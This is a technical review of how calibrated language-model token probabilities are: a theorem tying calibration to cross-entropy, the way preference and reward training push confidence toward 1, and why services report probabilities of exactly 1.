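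Suppose a model is 70 percent confident in its favored answer on each of a group of questions but gets only 60 percent of them right. Lowering its confidence from 70 to 60 percent on such questions, and moving the difference to the other answers, would reduce its average loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the logarithmic penalty on each token, so a well-trained model should already have learned corrections this simple.

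The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the favored answer by the same factor, $e^{\tau}$, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. On the log-odds scale, this simply adds $\tau$ to the model's confidence. Going from 70 to 60 percent takes a $\tau$ of about −0.44. For answers at a given confidence, the effect of a very small adjustment on the average loss is

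$$\left.\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\tau}\right|_{\tau=0} = \text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, while if it is underconfident, a positive $\tau$ lowers the loss. The slope is zero only if confidence and accuracy are equal. Because the loss is convex in $\tau$, a zero slope means that no value of $\tau$ would lower the loss further.

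Applying this at every confidence level gives the paper's main theorem. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment that depends only on its confidence in its favored answer can lower its average loss. This holds for any model, any set of questions and any rule for deciding which wordings count as the same answer. A second version covers imperfect models. A model is close to calibrated if and only if no such adjustment can lower its average loss by much.

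The theorem is fully proved, but it doesn't establish that training removes the savings. That conclusion requires two more steps, which are still conjectures with partial support.

One assumption is that after pretraining, no adjustment that is easy for the model to learn would lower its loss. In support, the paper cites an earlier theorem, which shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves almost nothing to gain from them. Real training doesn't necessarily reach that minimum, but the assumption is modest because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one.

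The other conjecture is that a model can adjust its confidence more easily when the answer is one letter, because it only has to change the probability of one token. Free text is harder because one answer can have several openings. To make both "Paris" and "It's Paris" less likely, the model has to change the probability of the first word, but "It's" could also begin "It's Rome". The model therefore has to estimate, before it writes anything, how likely each opening is to end in Paris.

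Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at every point in the answer, a small additional circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities. This shows that a model could represent the adjustment, but not that training would find it. They use the full argument to predict that a base model's answers will be calibrated if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct.

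A related idea goes back at least to *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). The paper reweights a model's probabilities for whole texts by $e^{\alpha f}$, where $f$ is a property of the text and $\alpha$ is a single fitted number. It proves that a suitable $\alpha$ both corrects the model's miscalibration with respect to $f$ and improves the model.

Kalai and colleagues use a simpler version of the argument, but it can't show whether near-certain answers are calibrated. Their definition of calibration takes every answer the model rates above a single threshold and compares the total probability the model gives those answers with their true total. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible wrong answers, which is about 0.3 percent for a question about someone's birthday, with 364 wrong dates. A model could satisfy this definition and still be badly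 overconfident at 99 percent.

### Tests on open-ended questions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their prediction in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), and TriviaQA and SimpleQA (both factual questions).

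The model answered each question 50 times after seeing five solved examples, and its sampled confidence was measured from those answers. It counted as right if its most common answer, regardless of wording, was correct. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematics problems, chain-of-thought (step-by-step reasoning before the answer).

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all of the evaluations. It made little difference whether the answer was a word or a sentence, which fits the theory that wording matters less than whether the model can predict the answer's meaning. Model size also made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration did improve with size in the 2022 tests, but those measured the token probabilities of lettered options, and small models may have trouble with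 that format.

Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on mathematics, though the same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer immediately. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often won by a modest margin. If 35 of 50 sampled solutions reach the correct number and the other 15 contain various errors, the confidence measured by sampling is only 70 percent, even though the most common answer is correct. The theory had predicted miscalibration here, though not its direction, because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem can't predict its final answer from the question alone.

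The team also tested the proposed cause more directly. They added a small set of weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to predict the distribution of that model's own final answers on GSM8K, given only the question. Where the predictions were good, the original model was usually well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor in all the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test covered 15 combinations of model and prompt on one set of problems.

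The theory may also explain why some image classifiers are severely overconfident and base models are not. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, people who train classifiers care mainly about the number of errors and often continue training after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises. If this explanation is right, the good calibration of base models depends on how developers train them, and training for too long on the same text could undo it.

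### Predicting text and being right

A base model's probabilities are predictions about text, and pretraining doesn't check whether that text is true, so a probable continuation can be false. If nearly every document repeats the same mistake, a model that predicts documents well should give that mistake a probability near 1.

Nakkiran and colleagues accept this limit. Their theory applies to questions that resemble the training text and whose correct answers match the likely answers in that text, and they name TruthfulQA as a dataset where they expect it to fail. The good result on TruthfulQA in 2022 doesn't contradict them, because the prompts included the true answer among the lettered options. In a prompt that looks like an exam, the most likely next letter is the one that would appear in an answer key, even if the misconception is more common elsewhere.

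*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against reading token probabilities as confidence. A model that is 80 percent confident in an answer gets the most questions right by always giving that answer. It would then produce the answer with probability 1, even though the answer's chance of being right would still be 0.8. This objection is strongest for models whose later training rewards correct answers. A base model is trained with cross-entropy, which penalizes a probability of 1 on anything that is wrong a fifth of the time, so the probability it gives an answer should stay close to the answer's chance of being right, as long as the training text is reliable.

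The tests described above mostly measure a short answer directly after a question written by a person, so their results may not hold for a probability of 0.99 that appears halfway through a long passage of the model's own writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compares a model's uncertainty about text it generates with its average penalty on human text. The two would match in a calibrated model, but uncertainty per token rises as the generated text gets longer, and the text gets worse. In models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, Cao found that larger models accumulate this error at about the same rate as smaller ones.

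### Above 99 percent

Neither the 2022 nor the 2025 experiments were designed to measure calibration above 99 percent confidence. With 50 samples per question, sampled confidence changes in steps of two percentage points, which is too coarse to separate 99 percent from 99.9. Nakkiran and colleagues also smooth their curves over a width of five percentage points, which blends together the results for the top few percent. With lettered options, a researcher can read a probability of 0.9993 directly instead of sampling, but the published charts group these values into wide bins.

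The theory also constrains rare, extreme miscalibration only weakly. This is an inference from the argument, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not report it. Training removes miscalibration because miscalibration increases the loss, and a problem that affects few answers increases the loss very little. The next table shows the extra loss for several kinds of overconfidence, first per affected answer and then averaged over all answers if 1 percent are affected.

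| Confidence | Share right | Extra loss per affected answer (nats) | Average extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.023 | 0.00023 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.0014 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.0014 | 0.000014 |

In the last three rows, the model makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies, but the loss added by this miscalibration shrinks about tenfold with each step up in confidence. Log loss penalizes each confident error heavily, but at 99.99 percent confidence such errors are too rare to add much to the total. A model could therefore be very close to the lowest loss it can reach and still be badly overconfident in its most confident answers.

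One reason to expect pretrained models to be calibrated near 1 is that near-certain tokens are common in ordinary text, where the end of a long word or the second half of a stock phrase is often obvious. A general tendency to assign 99.9 percent when 99 percent is correct would affect many tokens, so training would provide many examples of the error, and correcting it would reduce the loss.

However, that protects only the average over all near-certain tokens, and few of those tokens are answers to questions. Suppose one in 1,000 of the tokens that a model predicts with 99.9 percent probability is the answer to a factual question, and the rest are perfectly calibrated. If 10 percent of those answers were wrong, the error rate for the whole group would rise only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent. A model that can recognize factual questions could learn a separate correction for them, as Nakkiran and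 colleagues point out for their own question sets, but this would again reduce the loss very little.

Answering this question requires measurements, but a brief search of recent preprints found no study of how often base models are right when their confidence is above 99 percent, though one may exist. The closest evidence is the overconfidence that Kadavath and colleagues saw near the tails in 2022. It is consistent with the idea that training only weakly constrains extreme probabilities, but it comes from one model and an unusual true-or-false format, and it doesn't isolate answers above 99 percent confidence.

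Researchers could test calibration near 1 directly with existing methods. Several developers publish the weights of their base models, so researchers can read the probability a model assigns to each answer letter to as many decimal places as they need. They would need a multiple-choice test with a carefully checked answer key and enough questions to collect about 3,000 answers to which the model assigns a probability of 99.9 percent or more.

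## What does preference training do to high token probabilities?

Preference training tends to push the probability of a model's favored answer toward 1, even when the model learns nothing new about which answer is right. The mathematics of RLHF and DPO, the two best-known methods, predicts this effect, and most measurements show it. Two studies from 2023 found that preference training did little harm to calibration or even improved it, but the training they used may have been too weak to show the effect.

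### How a reward turns 80 percent into 99.9

In RLHF, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, since training on reward alone can leave a model repeating one high-scoring reply. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p/p₀) over the new model's responses. Here p₀(x) is the starting model's probability for response x, and p(x) is the new model's. Training therefore aims to maximize

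$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,R(x)-\beta\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

where R(x) is the reward for response x and β sets the weight of the penalty. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, give the solution:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, we can solve the second equation for R(x) and substitute the result into the first. The objective becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. That divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* maximizes the objective.

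Suppose a model can't tell a large group of questions apart. It gives answer A a probability of 80 percent and answer B 20 percent on each one, and A is right 80 percent of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated on them. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Because the model must give the same probabilities on every question, only the average reward matters, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The optimum multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.6/β).

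With β = 0.3, the odds rise from 4:1 to about 30:1, a probability of 96.7 percent. With β = 0.1, they rise to about 1,600:1, or 99.94 percent. In both cases, A is still right on only 80 percent of the questions.

The reward rises anyway because the model samples its answers at random. Suppose A is correct on 80 percent of questions and B on the other 20 percent. A model that answers A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time is right on 68 percent of the questions. After training, it is right on 78 percent with β = 0.3 and on almost 80 percent with β = 0.1. This helps a user who asks once, but the logarithmic penalty from pretraining would rise from 0.50 nats per question to 0.71 with β = 0.3 and 1.48 with β = 0.1.

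By the same calculation, if a calibrated model has two possible answers and gives the more likely one probability q, preference training raises that answer's log-odds by (2q − 1)/β.

| Confidence before training, equal to accuracy | Confidence after, β = 0.3 | Confidence after, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 74.5% | 91.7% |
| 70% | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| 80% | 96.7% | 99.94% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 99.996% |
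| 99% | 99.96% | 99.99994% |

With β = 0.1, every answer that started at 70 percent or more ends above 99 percent. An answer at 99.2 percent is then wrong almost a third of the time. These answers keep their order, so in this idealized case the model's confidence still separates safer answers from riskier ones, but they now differ by less than one percentage point.

Mukobi and colleagues point out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. In this view, the example goes wrong because training counts the same evidence twice. The average reward of 0.8 reflects the 80 percent that the model had already assigned to A.

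Unlike in this example, real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. A reward model also scores tone and helpfulness as well as correctness, so the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer may be small or even reversed. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so the same β can be weak in one project and strong in another.

### Why DPO can push probabilities apart without limit

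A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred response a to response b. Its loss for each pair is −ln σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the logistic function. DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses the solution above in reverse. Solving for the reward gives R(x) = β ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) + β ln Z, and ln Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The result is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the language model and its starting point:

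$$\text{loss}=-\ln\sigma(u),\qquad u=\beta\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}-\beta\ln\frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}$$

At the start of training, u is zero and the loss is 0.69. As u grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. So if the data always label a as the better response, training can keep reducing the loss by moving the two probabilities further apart.

The probabilities change much more than one would expect from the change in the loss, because the odds of a over b grow by a factor of exp(u/β). When u reaches 1, the loss is still 0.31, but with β = 0.1 the odds have grown about 22,000-fold. In a 200-token response, the odds at each token could have changed by only about 5 percent. If the two responses differ in only one token, such as the letter of an answer, the odds at that token change by the full factor.

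Disagreement among the people who compare the responses limits how much the odds grow, but only loosely. If a share s of them prefer a, the average loss is lowest when σ(u) = s, at which point the odds have grown by a factor of (s/(1 − s))^(1/β). With 80 percent agreement and β = 0.1, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. This limit disappears when the data contain just one judgment per pair and the model can memorize the pairs, because each pair then looks unanimous.

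Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use the term "preference collapse" for a model that favors a response more strongly than people do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs between 14 and 20 percentage points. The derivation above doesn't show why a tendency learned from comparing written replies should transfer to single letters, so this part of their explanation is based on observation.

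### Evidence that calibration gets worse

The best-known example is the pair of MMLU plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The pretrained model was close to calibrated, but according to the caption, post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Both versions did equally well on average on OpenAI's multiple-choice exams. "Post-training" covers everything OpenAI did after pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

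Kadavath and colleagues found something similar a year earlier, in a short experiment with models that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The same temperature worked on all three, which suggests that RLHF had made the models' probabilities more extreme in a fairly uniform way. If RLHF multiplied all log-odds by 2.5, for example, it would turn a confidence of 90 percent into 99.6 percent.

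The KL formula predicts a roughly similar pattern except at the top of the scale. With β = 0.3, it multiplies the log-odds of an 80 percent answer by 2.4 but of a 99 percent answer by only 1.7. A temperature that corrects the middle of the scale could therefore overcorrect the top. The published curves are too coarse to check this. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

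Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated in its sampled confidence, while the base and supervised models were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for training with cross-entropy, as in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Theirs is the cleanest of these comparisons, but it covers only one family of 7-billion-parameter models.

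Their wider survey shows that the effect depends on the task. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. But when the same kinds of model reasoned step by step, they were overconfident on competition mathematics and underconfident on grade-school problems.

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, give one of the few error rates for high token probabilities. They tested GPT-3.5 and the released version of GPT-4 on about 2,500 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 7 percent were wrong, compared with the 4 percent expected from a calibrated model. At a similar probability, 45 percent of GPT-3.5's answers were wrong.

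GPT-3.5's overall accuracy on these exams was between 49 and 59 percent, depending on the exam and the prompt, so the answers to which it gave a probability of 0.96 were hardly more accurate than its average answer. The contrast with GPT-4 doesn't measure the effect of preference training, because GPT-4 was a much more capable model. Nori and colleagues had access to GPT-4's base version, but they compared only its accuracy with that of the preference-trained version. The contrast does show that two chatbots from the same developer can have very different error rates at the same probability.

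### Studies that found little harm

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that calibration generally worsened before preference training, during instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and replies. They started from LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and measured its calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU. Calibration was worst when they adjusted all the model's weights on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and replies written by a GPT model. RLHF on the Alpaca-trained model did no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data.

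The comparison is uneven because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, and it had limited the damage to calibration in their own instruction-tuning experiments. Their published settings also omit β, so it is hard to tell how much RLHF could have changed the model.

Mukobi and colleagues applied RLHF to two versions of the same LLaMA model and found that it improved the calibration of the raw base model but worsened that of the instruction-tuned version. They measured calibration on MMLU by the mean squared distance between the reliability curve and the diagonal, where lower is better. The score went from 0.0212 to 0.0162 for the base model and from 0.0081 to 0.0102 for the instruction-tuned version.

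The reward scores help explain the difference. When RLHF started from the raw model, it did not significantly raise the reward, so there is little reason to expect the sharpening that comes from pursuing reward. When it started from the instruction-tuned model, the reward rose much more and calibration got worse. This is consistent with the direction the derivation predicts, but two training runs are weak evidence and the changes in calibration were small.

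| Study | Model before preference training | Preference training | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic base models | RLHF | Much worse, mostly reversible |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Much worse |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B after instruction tuning | RLHF with LoRA, β unknown | No significant change |
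| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, raw | RLHF, reward barely rose | Slightly better |
| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA-7B after instruction tuning | RLHF, reward rose | Slightly worse |

The effect of sharpening also depends on the starting model. Sharpening improves an underconfident model's calibration until its confidence matches its accuracy, and worsens it after that. A model that is already overconfident has less room to get worse, because its ECE can't exceed its error rate. Instruction tuning had already damaged the calibration of the model that Zhu and colleagues used for RLHF.

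The studies also measured different things. Mukobi and colleagues compared the curves bin by bin over all four answer options, which can give a sparsely filled bin as much weight as a full one. The raw LLaMA model gave no option a probability above 90 percent, so its score doesn't cover the range above that. Zhu and colleagues used the ECE, which can hide errors at the top of the scale. Neither result contradicts a sharp rise in errors above 99 percent, because neither study reported an error rate for that range.

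The two studies also disagree about instruction tuning, which greatly improved calibration in the study by Mukobi and colleagues. The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues found that some of their models were better calibrated on MMLU than raw LLaMA after one pass through the data, possibly because they had learned to follow the question format. Calibration then worsened as training continued. Repeated passes over a small set of similar replies make overfitting likely, which can undo the calibration that cross-entropy favors.

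Cross-entropy alone doesn't prevent collapse either. SuperHF, Mukobi and colleagues' alternative to RLHF, has the model write several replies, picks the one with the highest reward and trains on it with cross-entropy and a KL penalty. It improved calibration from both starting points, reaching 0.0158 and 0.0050, but without the KL penalty it produced nearly identical replies. In that case the model was learning to predict text that the reward had already filtered, so fitting the training data well no longer meant fitting the original range of answers.

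### Training with checkable rewards

Many current models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where a program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The incentive to sharpen remains, and without a KL penalty the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the answer most often right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, a 2026 paper on such training, notes that this kind of reward encourages models to guess when uncertain.

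A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has a further weakness at very high confidence. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight of ten answers are right, each right answer scores +0.5 and each wrong one −2, and training shifts probability toward the right answers. If all ten are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question provides no training signal.

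GRPO therefore rarely corrects a wrong answer the model is nearly certain of. If the model gives that answer 99.9 percent of the time, a group of eight samples will contain a different answer less than 1 percent of the time, and the different answer must also be right for the correction to happen. Pretraining doesn't have this weakness because its logarithmic penalty applies to every confident error.

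In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence during this kind of training, using GRPO on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They tested it on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with eight answers to each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The model's confidence became almost the same on every problem, a sign of saturation. A version of the ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

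The confidence values must come from a per-token average or from confidence the model states, because the probability of a whole solution of that length would be close to zero. They therefore can't be compared directly with the letter probabilities in the GPT-4 report. The exam has only 30 problems, and the model was badly overconfident before GRPO began, so the experiment is better evidence that confidence rose than of exactly how much miscalibration increased.

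When a model is trained only for correctness, any mixture of correct solutions earns the maximum reward. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they also offer a proof that such training must put all the probability on a single solution. Certainty isn't a problem when the solution is correct, but it is harmful when it spreads to questions the model can't solve. They argue that this is likely for questions similar to the ones in training.

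*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO-style training made the probabilities of Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adjusting the temperature can't undo this, because in a two-way choice it never changes which answers rank above others.

Recent papers often make the general claim. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained with checkable rewards as "systematically overconfident", and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes the harm to calibration as known, but both rely on earlier studies for this. All these papers propose remedies for overconfidence, which makes them a one-sided sample. The two GRPO experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the effect is in the much larger models that people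 use most.

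## What does a reported token probability of exactly 1 mean?

A reported token probability of exactly 1 usually means that the model's value was slightly below 1 and some step in the calculation rounded it up. Depending on the step, the value could have been 0.998 or 0.99999999. If the model wrote out its reasoning first, even an accurate value near 1 mainly shows that the answer agrees with the reasoning.

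In exact arithmetic, the softmax function can't produce a 1. It gives token i, with score sᵢ, the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so every other token in the vocabulary keeps a small share of the probability. The exception is when a program rules out all other tokens in advance, for example to enforce an output format.

### How 0.999 turns into 1

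Computers store probabilities in formats with a limited number of binary digits, so each format leaves a gap between 1 and the next value below it. A probability in the upper half of that gap rounds up to 1.

| Number format | Largest value below 1 | Rounds to 1 above | Log-odds at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.9961 | 0.9980 | 6.2 |
| float16 (16 bits) | 0.99951 | 0.99976 | 8.3 |
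| float32 (32 bits) | 0.99999994 | 0.99999997 | 17.3 |

Engineers use the 16-bit formats to save memory and time. One of these formats, bfloat16, stores both 99.85 percent and 99.9999 percent as 1, although the first implies 15 errors in 10,000 answers and the second implies one in a million. Preference training pushes many answers into this range. In the earlier example, it raised a probability from 80 percent to 99.94 percent, which bfloat16 would also store as 1.

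Services usually return the logarithm of the probability, which is 0 when the probability is 1. Floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1, so a logarithm can preserve differences that the probability would lose. The sample output in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, includes a log probability of −0.0000038, which corresponds to a probability of 99.99962 percent. (The page labels the sample as GPT-6 Sol, but its timestamp is from December 2023, so it shows the format and not that model's behavior.) If a service that reports logarithms this precisely returns exactly 0, either it lost the difference from 1 in an earlier step or the probability was even closer to 1.

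Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, suggest quantization as a possible cause but don't test it. Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, in fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Coarser weights change the scores, but in exact arithmetic the softmax of those scores is still below 1. Quantization can therefore produce an exact 1 only if it spreads the scores very far apart or if the last steps also use low precision.

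Simple rounding has the same effect. A service that returns three decimal places turns everything from 0.9995 up into 1.000.

When an interface returns only the most likely tokens, a probability well below 1 can turn into a reported probability of exactly 1. OpenAI's interface returns at most 20 tokens per position and reports −9999 as the log probability of a chosen token outside the top 20, which becomes zero when a program converts it to a probability. When Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4o, they could see only the top five tokens. They set the probability of any missing answer letter to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the five tokens are "C" at 0.90 and four that are not answer letters, such as "The". After rescaling, C has a probability of 0.90/0.90, which is exactly 1.

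Michael and colleagues don't expect the missing options to affect their findings much, because those options are the least likely ones. That is reasonable for an average over the whole scale, but at the top of the scale, a missing option with a probability of 0.1 percent accounts for the difference between 99.9 and 100 percent.

### How often models return exact certainty

Zellinger and Thomson studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and the question goes to a more expensive model if the first model's confidence is too low. They tested nine chat models on six sets of questions. On MMLU, they measured a model's confidence as the highest probability it assigned to any answer letter.

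| Model | MMLU answers with exact certainty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.1% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0% | 42.5% |

GPT-4o mini returned a probability of exactly 1 twice as often as GPT-4o but was less accurate, and the most accurate model almost never did. The share of exact 1s is therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy.

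Zellinger and Thomson don't report how often answers with a reported probability of 1 were wrong. GPT-4o mini gave about 700 such answers to the 1,531 questions and got about 384 questions wrong overall. The error rate among those 700 could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all the errors were among the other 831 answers, to about 55 percent, if all were among the 700. The true rate is probably far from both extremes.

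The type of question also matters. On the open-ended sets, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and read the probability of "Y", counting exactly 0 or exactly 1 as certainty. Qwen2.5 72B was never certain on MMLU, but by this measure it was certain on 79.4 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Llama 3.1 405B was certain on only 0.5 percent of the same problems. Both models ran on the commercial service Fireworks, so its output format alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Fireworks may have run the two models at different precision, or Qwen's scores may have been further apart.

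### Spreading out the values near 1

To calibrate these raw probabilities, Zellinger and Thomson used logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds that an answer is right as a + b × input and fits a and b to questions with known answers. With the raw probability as the input, a step from 0.99 to 0.9999 changes the predicted log-odds about as much as a step from 0.50 to 0.51. Differences near 1, where most of the values lie, therefore have little effect on the prediction.

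They therefore transformed the probability first:

$$\xi=\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

For probabilities near 1, ξ is almost identical to the log-odds (4.61 against 4.60 at 99 percent), so it also clearly separates 99 percent from 99.9 percent. For the yes-or-no checks, a two-sided version also spreads out values near 0.

If the regression gives a = 0 and b = 0.4, it lowers a raw probability of 99 percent to 86 percent and one of 99.99 percent to 97.5 percent. If the input were the raw probability instead of its log-odds, the two results would be almost the same unless b were enormous, which would distort the rest of the scale.

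At a probability of exactly 1, ξ is infinite. Zellinger and Thomson replace each infinite value with the largest finite one in their training data, so an exact 1 is treated the same as the highest probability below 1 in that data. This makes the regression possible, but it can't recover differences between answers that were all reported as 1. GPT-4o mini's 700 such answers all get the same corrected confidence, so a program that should act only above 99 percent has to act on all of them or none.

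The next table shows the ECE on MMLU after logistic regression, with and without the transform. The regression was fitted on 285 questions and tested on the other 1,531.

| Model | ECE without transform | ECE with transform | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14.8% | 4.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.2% | 4.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.1% | 3.8% | 42.5% |

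Both columns describe corrected confidence, so the fall from 14.8 to 4.7 percent shows what the transform adds to the correction, not how badly calibrated the raw probabilities were. Across all models and question sets, the transform reduced the ECE by an average of 28.2 percent, though it slightly increased the ECE in a few cases. It also helped models that never returned an exact 1, because their probabilities were also clustered near 1.

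The correction changes none of the answers, so GPT-4o mini still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. Its ECE is now about the same as GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o is almost nine points more accurate. Llama 3.2 1B has a lower ECE than either of them and gets more than half the questions wrong.

### When the reasoning already contains the answer

A probability near 1 can also be numerically accurate but weak evidence that the answer is right, when it measures how reliably the model repeats a conclusion it has already written. For example, if a model reasons step by step, writes "therefore the answer is C", and must then give the letter of its answer, C is by far the most likely token even if the reasoning is wrong.

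The uncertainty lies in the reasoning, which could have gone differently. If r stands for a possible reasoning text, the overall probability that the model answers C is

$$P(C\mid\text{question})=\sum_r P(r\mid\text{question})\,P(C\mid\text{question},r)$$

The service returns only the last factor, which is the probability of the answer letter given the one reasoning text the model wrote. Suppose 70 of 100 reasoning texts conclude that the answer is C and 30 conclude that it is B, and the model then repeats each conclusion with a probability of 0.999. All 100 replies have the same letter probability, but at least 30 of them must be wrong because B and C cannot both be correct.

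Michael and colleagues ran into this problem in a preregistered study, for which they had published their analysis plan in advance. They intended to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but their prompts asked for brief reasoning before the answer. They concluded that the reasoning significantly biased the token probabilities, so they moved the comparison to an appendix, which gives results for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models with a warning about the bias.

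In that comparison, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were usually somewhat worse calibrated. Michael and colleagues suggest that token probabilities are not designed to capture the overall chance of being right. But the reasoning text alone could produce the same result, so the comparison doesn't show which signal is better when a model answers directly.

A researcher can avoid the bias by asking for the letter first, but this measures confidence in the answer the model gives without reasoning, which may be different and worse. The researcher can instead use sampled confidence, which is 70 percent for C in the example.

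### Which services still return token probabilities

Outsiders can no longer see token probabilities from many leading commercial models. OpenAI offers them only when its models answer without reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6.1 Sol or the more capable GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log probabilities. Its November entry on the newer GPT-6.2 models doesn't mention log probabilities.

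Access to token probabilities can be unreliable even where it exists. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that several models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but often produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives.

Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025, with a guide by Dong (2025), *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them had worked with Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro but now failed. When a developer asked about this on Google's forum (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), someone who appears to be Google staff replied that log probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models". The older Gemini 2.5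 Flash still returned them.

Models with published weights have none of these restrictions, and anyone who runs one can do the final calculation in higher precision.

Losing access to token probabilities matters less for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final answer letter would mostly be close to 1 anyway. But outsiders also can't see the probabilities of tokens within the reasoning, or check how well the most capable models are calibrated when they answer directly.

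### What outsiders can measure without them

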